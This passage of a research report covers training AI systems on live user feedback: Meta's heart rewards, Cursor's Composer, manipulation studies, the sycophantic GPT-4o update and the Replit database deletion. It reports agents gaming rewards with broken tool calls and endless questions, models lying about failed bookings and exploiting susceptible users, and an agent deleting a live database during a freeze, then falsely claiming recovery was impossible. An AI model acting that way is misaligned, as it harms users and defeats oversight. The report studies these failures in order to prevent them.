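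A report may also never reach anyone who can act on it. The shop can change its prompt, but if the pressure comes from the underlying model, only the company that trained the model can correct it there, and the customer may not know which company that is. OpenAI can take action against accounts that break its usage policies, and an outside researcher deliberately testing whether ChatGPT will write a scam message may look exactly like a scammer in the logs. Unless the developer offers a way to declare such tests, a careful tester may not run them or may not mention the results.

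Shen and colleagues propose giving users incentives to take part and guidance from experts, the company and each other. For agents, the most useful step might be a report button that attaches the full trace. The customer could then say what felt wrong, and whoever opened the report would find the policy rule she never saw.

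## Live trials that used user feedback as the reward

Meta and Cursor have both trained live systems to get better reactions from users. Those reactions are noisy, but an A/B test can still show whether a newly trained model gets better ones. Better reactions don't necessarily mean that users are better off, so the side effects of each trial matter as much as the gains.

### Meta's heart reactions

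Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of replies get one. They chose hearts as the feedback to use partly because users who gave more of them tended to stay. A share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day went with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and come back.

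The team trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. A random sample of one million replies would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so they raised the number to 100,000, or 10% of the training data. They counted every reply without a heart as a negative example, even though most of those users had probably just not reacted. On later conversations, the reward model scored a reply that had received a heart higher than one that hadn't about 85% of the time.

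The team then checked whether the scores predicted live results. Ten versions of the chatbot answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the team compared each version's average score with the change in how often it earned hearts in an A/B test. The correlation was 0.95, with a 95% interval of about 0.80 to 0.99 because there were only ten versions. Even the low end would make the score a useful check before release. However, none of these versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the score may not stay reliable once a model is trained to raise it.

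### What a score of 50% means

The reward model learned from data with 100 times too many hearts, so its outputs are far too high to be real probabilities. The correction uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The real odds of a heart are 0.001/0.999, or 1 to 999. In the training data they are 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9, which is 111 times higher. If the team sampled at random within each group, the extra hearts multiplied every reply's odds by 111, and dividing by 111 reverses this:

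true odds = odds from the reward model / 111

An output of 50% means odds of 1. The true odds are then 1/111, and the true probability is 1/112, or about 0.9%.

| Reward model's output | Corrected chance of a heart |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.018% |
| 10% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.89% |
| 90% | 7.5% |

The correction divides all the odds by the same number, so it doesn't change how the replies rank. In training, Han and colleagues generated four replies at a time and favoured the one with the best score, which would be the same reply with or without the correction.

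The scores don't accurately predict the actual heart rate. Before training on hearts, the chatbot's average score was 0.0221, which would mean hearts on 2.2% of replies, about 22 times the live rate of roughly 0.1%. Correcting that average gives 0.02%, about a fifth of the live rate. Some of the mismatch may come from using a fixed set of prompts. A developer has to correct each reply's score before averaging, because a few replies with very high scores can account for most of the hearts.

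Averaging uncorrected scores can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose every reply from model A scores 50%, while half of model B's replies score 90% and half score 2%. A has the higher average, 50% against 46%, but users would give hearts to 0.89% of A's replies and about 3.8% of B's. The 0.95 correlation suggests that this problem was small among Meta's ten versions, perhaps because their scores were spread similarly.

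### More hearts and less help

Han and colleagues trained three models that differed only in the weight on hearts, with the weight on helpfulness fixed at 0.7 and the weight on safety at 0.3. Each signal scored replies to its own set of prompts, unlike in a simple weighted sum. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three models, and each model received at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
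|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in average predicted score | – | +18% | +33% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The 95% interval is 19% to 37% for the 28% gain and 0.7% to 19% for the 9.7% gain. Both intervals treat every message as independent, although one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. Ren and Ahn's split-user test showed how often this assumption produces false positives, so the 9.7% gain is doubtful, while the 28% gain is much more secure. The reward model ranked the two gains correctly but overestimated both.

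Han and colleagues describe the loss in helpfulness as 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. These percentages mean little, because scores learned from pairwise comparisons have no natural zero. The differences between scores are more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 0.07 at the lower weight means that raters would prefer the original model's reply about 52% of the time, and the gap of 0.25 at the higher weight means about 56%. The average loss is modest, though some replies could be much worse.

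The hearts reward model also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because users rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering these cases out of its training data helped only slightly, so the team kept them and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. Safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point at both weights.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for improving tone.

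The reward also favoured farewells. People often add a heart as they leave, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In one case, the high-scoring reply to a user's greeting said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The model trained with the 0.3 weight sometimes said goodbye on every turn. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model.

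The word "bye" probably explains little of the 28% gain in hearts per reply. An extra 2.1% of replies contained it, and if those replies received hearts at a rate 0.1 percentage points above average, the overall rate would rise by about 0.002 points. The actual rise was 0.028 points. But ending conversations early could also raise the rate by reducing the number of replies. If a conversation shrinks from ten replies to eight and the user still leaves one heart, hearts per reply rise by 25% even though the user is no happier.

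Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. An unwanted goodbye would then get no reward, whereas with a weighted reward, enough hearts can make up for an unhelpful reply.

### A later Meta project that relied on annotators

Another Meta team tried users' reactions but decided against using them as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came instead from trained annotators, who judged which replies were more engaging. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests.

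Nie and colleagues found that thumbs-up reactions had the same bias towards endings, and they compare it to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Users also tended not to give a thumbs-up when the model asked a clarifying question, but to give one to the final answer, so a reward model trained on these reactions undervalued questions and favoured wordy answers. Reaction rates also differed between uses such as romantic role play and image generation, so a reward model could predict reactions by recognising the type of conversation instead of judging the reply. The researchers kept only two predictions, whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue within ten minutes, and used them as extra scores when selecting training examples.

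Annotators' judgements didn't prevent over-optimisation. For version 12, a reward model trained on users' conversations scored the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the share of days on which people used the product barely changed, and the amount of use among those who used it fell by 2.9%. Predicted quality rose while the live result got worse, as in Gao and colleagues' simulations.

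The team now treats disagreement between the two reward models as a warning and tries to keep the preference for a new version below 65%. That limit is based largely on one failure, so it may not suit other products. The check against a second reward model is easier to use elsewhere.

Some unwanted habits came from the training conversations, not the reward. The team removed emojis from the text that the reward model scored, but the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. Earlier turns in the conversations contained emojis, and the chatbot copied them.

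*PushGen* (2025), which describes a live notification service, notes that celebrities' names and specific numbers attract clicks, so training on clicks could teach a model to invent them. The developers therefore put off reinforcement learning and used a reward model only to choose among generated notifications. In an A/B test, the chosen notifications had a 14% higher click rate than the ones they replaced.

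### When a code editor should stay silent

Cursor's completion model, Tab, must decide whether a suggestion is worth the interruption. Say an accepted suggestion earns *a*, a rejected one loses *b*, and staying silent earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of:

*ap* − *b*(1 − *p*) = (*a* + *b*)*p* − *b*

The expected reward is positive when *p* is above *b*/(*a* + *b*). Cursor's simplified reward uses *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 0.25, so the threshold is 25%. A developer who wanted a 40% threshold could use 0.6 and 0.4. Only the ratio of *a* to *b* affects the threshold, so rewards of 3 and −1 also give 25%. The model learns from programmers' keypresses how likely they are to accept a suggestion, but the developer decides how many rejections one acceptance offsets.

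Cursor trained Tab itself to withhold some suggestions. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with GitHub Copilot's approach in 2022, when a separate model scored each situation and hid suggestions scoring below 15%. Cursor's training method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an old version don't show how users would respond to the new one's behaviour. Cursor therefore released new versions throughout the day, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release each one and collect the next batch of data. Similarly, Nie and colleagues found that training on conversations from the latest model instead of older ones raised use among active users by 10.6%.

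The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the improvement was mostly fewer interruptions. For example, if programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

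The simplified reward would also favour trivial suggestions. A closing bracket with a 95% chance of acceptance earns 0.70 on average, while a whole function with a 45% chance earns only 0.20, even though it saves far more work. Cursor's actual reward accounts for the size of the suggestion.

### Retraining a coding agent every five hours

Cursor later applied live training to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours that starts with billions of tokens of use. Cursor converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it. If the tests show no serious decline, Cursor releases the new version.

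In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The agent also responded 10.3% faster, which alone may have improved users' mood. Cursor doesn't give sample sizes or margins of error.

The share of edits that users keep can also rise because the agent attempts less. Suppose it makes 80 safe edits, of which users keep 76, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep 10. Users keep 86% of the edits. If the agent stops making risky edits, the share rises to 95%, but users lose ten edits they would have kept.

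Composer learned to avoid difficult work in two ways. One was to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor was discarding those examples, which amounted to giving them a reward of 0.

Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1 and a broken call scores 0. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so a broken call is better. On a task with an 80% chance of success, an attempt averages 0.6, so attempting is better. Cursor's fix was to penalise broken calls, which works only if the penalty is large enough. If a broken call scores −1, an attempt with any chance of success is better. If it scores −0.5, a broken call is still better on tasks with less than a 25% chance of success.

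The agent also began asking clarifying questions in place of risky edits. Part of the reward came from its edits, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Suppose an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if not, and a question scores 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept scores −0.2 on average, so asking is better. This is sensible if the answer makes the edit more likely to succeed. But if the chance rises only to 45%, editing still averages −0.1, so asking again is better. The agent could keep asking indefinitely, and its rate of editing began to fall sharply.

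Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but hasn't published the new formula. One possible fix is to subtract 0.3 from the reward for each question. A question that raises the chance of success from 40% to 80% would then score 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, compared with −0.2 for editing at once. A question that raises it only to 45% would score −0.4, so editing at once would be better. Hearts had pushed Meta's chatbot the other way, towards too few questions, so a developer can't assume that live feedback will lead an agent to ask the right number of questions.

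Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test for the opposite fault, editing code when the user only asked a question. Running that test alongside a check on the editing rate would catch both unwanted edits and failures to edit.

A single reward for a long session also gives little information about which step went wrong, because one failed tool call among hundreds barely changes the total. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes adding a short written hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. Training then brings what the model does without the hint closer to what it would do with the hint. This applies qualitative feedback to a particular step, but a person or a program still has to find the mistake and write a good hint.

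### Do real users make reward hacking harder to hide?

Jackson and colleagues say that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, but also "harder for the model to get away with". They argue that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. But reward hacking happens where the reward fails to capture what users want, so this last argument doesn't address it.

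Cursor's examples give the claim little support. Cursor found the excess questions through monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention user complaints or say how Cursor discovered the broken tool calls. At Meta, heart reactions rose along with the unwanted farewells, which the team found by examining the replies.

Meta's version 12 is better evidence for Cursor's view. Scores from the reward model, one of the training signals, rose while users' engagement fell. Meta could see the problem in live use because it measured engagement separately. In the hearts trial, the team trained on a prediction of the same reaction that it counted in the A/B test, so success on that measure couldn't reveal a hack. Live users are therefore most useful for catching hacks when the company tracks something that it isn't training on.

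Users also have to notice the harm before they respond. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, by which time they can object to a pointless question but often haven't discovered a security flaw. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release 33 versions during a week-long A/B test. Such a test can assess the training process as a whole, but a fault could appear in one version and disappear in a later one before anyone measured it.

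Cheating can also be detected in simulations. While training Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks, Cursor used automated monitoring tools that caught the agent recovering deleted code from a leftover cache and by decompiling another program. Monitoring during Composer 2's simulated training had also caught that agent writing long passages of reasoning into code comments. In all these cases, looking at what the agent did was more useful than looking at its score.

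### Manipulation learned from simulated approval

A reward hack that pleases the users it harms would raise live measures as well as the reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), before Meta and Cursor published their trials. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model that is now long out of date. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also simulated the users and rated the conversations, except in one setting where GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings. Each round of training encouraged the behaviour in the best-rated conversations and discouraged the behaviour in the worst-rated ones.

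In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and gave worse ratings if the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted approval for harmful behaviour such as drug abuse. These changes appeared within a few rounds.

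The team then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users were susceptible, meaning that those users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model still learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. This targeting maximizes the reward. If approval scores 1 and disapproval scores −1, good advice for everyone averages 0.96 because it pleases 98% of users. Encouraging everyone averages −0.96, while encouraging only the susceptible 2% averages 1. The manipulative model would therefore score slightly higher in an A/B test that measured satisfaction.

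Standard tests would probably have missed the harm too. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data, even up to 75% of it, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings and discouraged users from booking instead. Bengio and colleagues also warn that training against deception can reward deception that is harder to detect.

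No real users took part. The descriptions of the susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, although the result held when the descriptions differed in other ways. Manipulation of real users would depend on whether susceptible people show their susceptibility in conversation and reward the harmful replies.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, extended the work to 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible, and the team measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the rest. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited susceptible users less, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. Larger models exploited them more in two other settings, general advice (correlation 0.81) and political questions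 (0.72).

The therapy and advice settings were similar enough for the researchers to change one into the other step by step. In the advice setting, telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and exploitation. The results came close to those in the therapy setting only after the researchers also stated outright that the users were vulnerable and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem better both at heeding an explicit warning and at picking up on a user's unspoken wish for approval.

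Safety training protected some models. Two models without it exploited susceptible therapy users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models the same size as those two showed little or no exploitation. Eshuijs and colleagues think the training method matters too. In each round, Williams and colleagues picked the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply could enter training if it scored well. A reply with a 1% chance of appearing in any one conversation has an 80% chance of appearing at least once in 160. Each update in the newer study used only ten replies, which lowers that chance to about 10%.

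Developers can't easily tell in advance which models will be safe. Three of the models showed no exploitation in the therapy setting before training, but one of them ended up worse than two smaller models. Most of the seven safety benchmarks the researchers tried did not predict the outcome. A sycophancy benchmark predicted it in the advice setting, where the model had to infer what the user wanted to hear. All the users were simulated, and the largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones.

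One defence is to ask for feedback later. *RLHS* (2025) proposes hindsight simulation, in which the person judges the reply after seeing how things might turn out. Suppose a booking fails, and 90% of users approve when the agent says that their ticket is booked, while 30% approve when it admits the error. Training on those reactions would reward the lie. If users rated the conversation after learning that no ticket exists, approval of the lie might fall to 5%, and training would favour the honest reply. This requires the simulation to predict the outcome correctly. A model with no record of the failed booking would show users a false outcome. Checking whether code edits remain in use avoids that problem by waiting for a real outcome, but a flawed edit can remain in use because nobody has noticed the flaw.

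## Case reports of the GPT-4o update and the Replit database deletion

In April 2025, many ChatGPT users encountered sycophancy when OpenAI released an update so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. Three months later, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

At the time of the update, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and most people used it as a chatbot, not as an agent with tools. OpenAI's fullest account of the update is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model. This update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data, among others. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down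 ratings.

It isn't clear how new this signal was. Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, took it to be the first time thumbs data had influenced the model in this way. But OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs data as a normal part of teaching its models. OpenAI hasn't published the signal's weight before or after the update.

Before a launch, OpenAI ran safety tests, offline tests on fixed sets of prompts, a small A/B test, and "vibe checks", its name for hands-on sessions with experienced staff. The safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec included an instruction to avoid it.

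Offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

Employees gave the New York Times a more damaging account. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff. Engineers had built many candidate versions, and one called HH did best in the A/B test. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If they are right,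 OpenAI overruled a specific concern about sycophancy rather than a vague unease.

OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update because of positive signals from users, despite a warning from testers, and later called this "the wrong call". A company deciding whether to delay a launch on a tester's hunch needs to know how often such hunches are right. If a faulty launch does ten times as much harm as a delay, delaying is worthwhile whenever the chance of a serious fault is above 10%. To estimate that chance, OpenAI would need a record of its testers' past warnings, including the ones that came to nothing, but its account describes only this one.

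### Complaints, a prompt change and the rollback

OpenAI released the update over two days, 24 and 25 April. Users complained almost immediately. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying reports, including one that ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

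By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours.

The public could hate a model that test users had liked because A/B tests measure averages, and a small share of strong objections hardly changes an average. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so if 1% of them objected, that would be 5 million people, any of whom could post a screenshot for others to try to reproduce.

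The rollback didn't remove all of the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March whose gains in maths, science and coding it wanted to keep. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Altman and other leaders had also received strange emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The problem therefore existed before the April complaints, which came after it suddenly got worse.

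### What OpenAI established and what it believed

OpenAI could establish from its own records the update's contents, the test results, the testers' comments and when it acted, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. Its "early assessment" was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have made the model sycophantic. It believed that these changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs signal had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

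Changes that are harmless separately can cause a problem together. In a hypothetical example, the primary reward scores a candid reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.12 to the flattering reply's score. With one or two of the changes, the candid reply still scores higher. With all three, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.06. Testing each change separately would reveal no problem, and removing any one of them would fix it, so it makes little sense to ask which one was the cause.

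To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without it and compare the two models. Testing every combination of the three changes it named would take eight models. OpenAI published no such comparison. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff who examined HH's training found that it gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. This fits the company's account, but they report no data to support it. Georgetown Law also quotes an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour, which would be a further cause separate from the reward.

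Research on other models gives more reason to doubt that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone caused the sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of openly available models from successive stages of training. The models already deferred to claims in the user's prompt before any training on preferences. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent at first and appeared after later training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that the largest single rise in sycophancy generally came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI's updates also include this stage. Shapira and colleagues consider the public accounts consistent with their theory of how preference training amplifies sycophancy,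 but say that such accounts leave the mechanism unresolved.

### Why the A/B test missed the problem

OpenAI's A/B tests compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Flattery can improve all three, so the tests could score it as an improvement. A larger sample would only have measured the same things more precisely. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help if users come to regret being flattered, but HH's users were already returning more often.

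A better test would have measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI could have taken a random sample of replies from each version and had people mark the sycophantic ones, or used an automated judge whose ratings had been checked against people's. This could have been quick. If the new version had raised the share of sycophantic replies from 5% to 8%, about 1,060 replies per version, each to a different user, would have given an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

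Testers could also measure flattery with paired prompts. According to the Model Spec, the facts in an answer to an objective question shouldn't change with how the user phrases the question. A tester could extend this to opinions by giving the model each of several business plans twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the model approved 80% of the plans in the first case and 50% in the second, the 30-point gap would measure flattery without anyone having to judge the plans' quality.

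### Experiments on whether people prefer flattery

People rate sycophantic answers more highly, at least when the alternative is criticism. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged that the poster was wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either affirmed the poster's actions or agreed with the forum. In the second experiment, some participants were also told that a person had written the reply. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight rounds.

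The table gives the average difference between the sycophantic and critical conditions on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined dispute | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

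Participants also trusted the sycophantic source more. Those told that a person had written the reply rated it more highly than those told that an AI had, but the effect of sycophancy on their judgement did not differ significantly between the two groups. In an exploratory analysis of what participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones.

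These results explain how a sycophantic model could win an A/B test, but they don't show that people prefer flattery to tactful honesty. According to an earlier version of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one model in the live chat was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as the opposite. Some of the preference may therefore be a dislike of being condemned. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, partly because participants often read neutral replies as agreement.

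Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, so the preference comes from comparing two groups' ratings, not from anyone choosing between the two. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, and some participants may have been right to feel justified. The outcomes were mostly intentions that participants stated after a single conversation.

Asking users whether a reply was honest probably wouldn't have revealed the April update's sycophancy either. Participants described the sycophantic and critical models as objective or fair about equally often. The replies in the imagined disputes came from a version of GPT-4o released in November 2024, which is further evidence that the April update increased an existing tendency.

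### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when only qualitative signals point to a problem and A/B results look good
- give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing
- add sycophancy tests to the launch process, and improve its offline tests and A/B experiments
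- in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch
- announce even subtle updates and explain known limitations

There is good evidence that OpenAI kept its promise on sycophancy tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In an early A/B test, OpenAI also graded a random sample of live replies for sycophancy, the kind of measurement that the April test lacked. Sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users.

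OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used a different grader to measure the result, so the improvement may be overstated.

In October 2025, OpenAI added further tests, including one for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, which it had studied in April but not used in launch decisions. In February 2026, it also announced a change to the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant that Altman described as "Not a huge change", as The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports. OpenAI had failed to make a similar announcement in April 2025.

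OpenAI's most important promise was to let behaviour block a launch. It did this in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), which relies on a Wall Street Journal report, the model was less prone to laziness, but it wasn't always honest about what it had done and would push ahead without asking permission. The report doesn't say that OpenAI cancelled the release on testers' impressions alone, despite good measurements, which was the choice it faced in April 2025.

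In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" because the safer model was not connecting with users. One of the accompanying goals was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The number of daily users is the same kind of measure that had favoured HH, although a company can increase it without flattery.

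### The Replit database deletion

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, tried it in July 2025 and wrote about it as he went. He had declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without permission. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

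Lemkin posted about the deletion on 18 July, with screenshots. According to SFist (2025), he said the agent had also fabricated reports and user data and had told him that recovery was impossible. The claim about recovery was false, and The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes.

Accounts of the recovery differ slightly. Vanlightly writes that Lemkin tried the rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a Fast Company interview with Replit's chief executive that credits Replit with recovering the data. The interview adds that the app and its database were both inside Replit and that Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days. On either account, a user who believed the agent might have given up on data that was still recoverable.

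When Lemkin pressed for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked", a word that Tom's Hardware and others repeated. The reply is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain a failure may produce a plausible but wrong explanation.

One user's report was enough to expose the fault because it was easy to check that the records had been deleted. A single flattering reply is much weaker evidence of a fault, because the person might have deserved the praise. Lemkin also had an audience, and he was watching closely because he was testing the service. A customer with neither advantage might have blamed themselves or written to the support desk, and the public would never have known about the deletion.

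### Why Replit changed access and not the reward

Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said publicly that the company had started to separate development databases from live ones automatically. He said it was also working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

These changes deal with the immediate weakness, which was that the freeze existed only as an instruction while the agent still had permission to delete live data. If an agent ignored a freeze once in every 10,000 commands, and its users together ran 500,000 commands a day during freezes, there would be 50 violations a day. Further training that made violations ten times rarer would still leave 5 a day. An agent without access to the live database could not delete it during any of these violations.

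An access limit is also much easier to verify. Reviewers would need to check about 30,000 randomly chosen sessions to confirm that a failure occurs in fewer than one in 10,000, whereas an engineer can check a permission by trying to delete a test record and confirming that the deletion is blocked. A single incident also provides very little training data.

Separate databases do not prevent false reports, but the reward used in training does affect them. OpenAI trained its GPT-5 reasoning model on tasks that it could not complete, such as coding without the necessary network access, and rewarded it for admitting this. In similar tests, the model gave deceptive answers in 17% of coding tasks, compared with 47% for the earlier o3. When its browsing tools were broken, the rate was 11%, compared with 61% for o3. Although this was a different company's model, the results suggest that an agent like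 Replit's needs restricted access to prevent the deletion and better training to report it honestly.

### The two cases compared

| | GPT-4o update | Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | Expert testers, before launch | The user, after the deletion |
| What made it public | Many users' posts | One user's posts |
| Speed of the response | Prompt change about three days after release began; rollback started the next day | Changes announced within days |
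| What gave no warning | Offline tests and the A/B test | No reported alarm, and the agent's own reports were false |
| First correction | System prompt, then the earlier model | Access to live databases |
| Later correction | Sycophancy score in the reward and in launch tests | A planning mode |

OpenAI had a warning about the GPT-4o update before launch but gave it too little weight, so better detection alone wouldn't have prevented the release. In the Replit case, Lemkin had already given the agent the right instruction, but nothing enforced it. Permissions can block a deletion but not a flattering tone, so the two cases need different fixes.

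Neither case shows how common such faults are, because the number of public reports also depends on how many sessions there are and what share of those affected notice the fault and publicise it. Suppose an agent deletes live data in one of every 10,000 sessions and 1% of victims publicise it. A million sessions would then produce one public report on average. They would also produce one on average if the deletion rate were 100 times lower and every victim publicised it.

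Vanlightly describes how Google's Gemini CLI agent destroyed a user's files a few days later, and Pearl mentions an agent that emptied a Meta researcher's inbox. These cases show that the problem wasn't limited to Replit, but they became known in the same way, and the number of sessions is still missing. Exposure to the GPT-4o update is better known because the update went to everyone using the default model, but OpenAI hasn't published what share of that version's replies were sycophantic.

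Public cases are also a poor guide to how well human review works. Faults that testers stop before release seldom become news (GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception), so the published record makes reviewers look less effective than they are. The record also omits faults that nobody has noticed, which has the opposite effect.

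## Surveys and interviews on how teams review agents, and the costs

Researchers have asked teams how they routinely review their agents, because public failures reveal little about this. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use.

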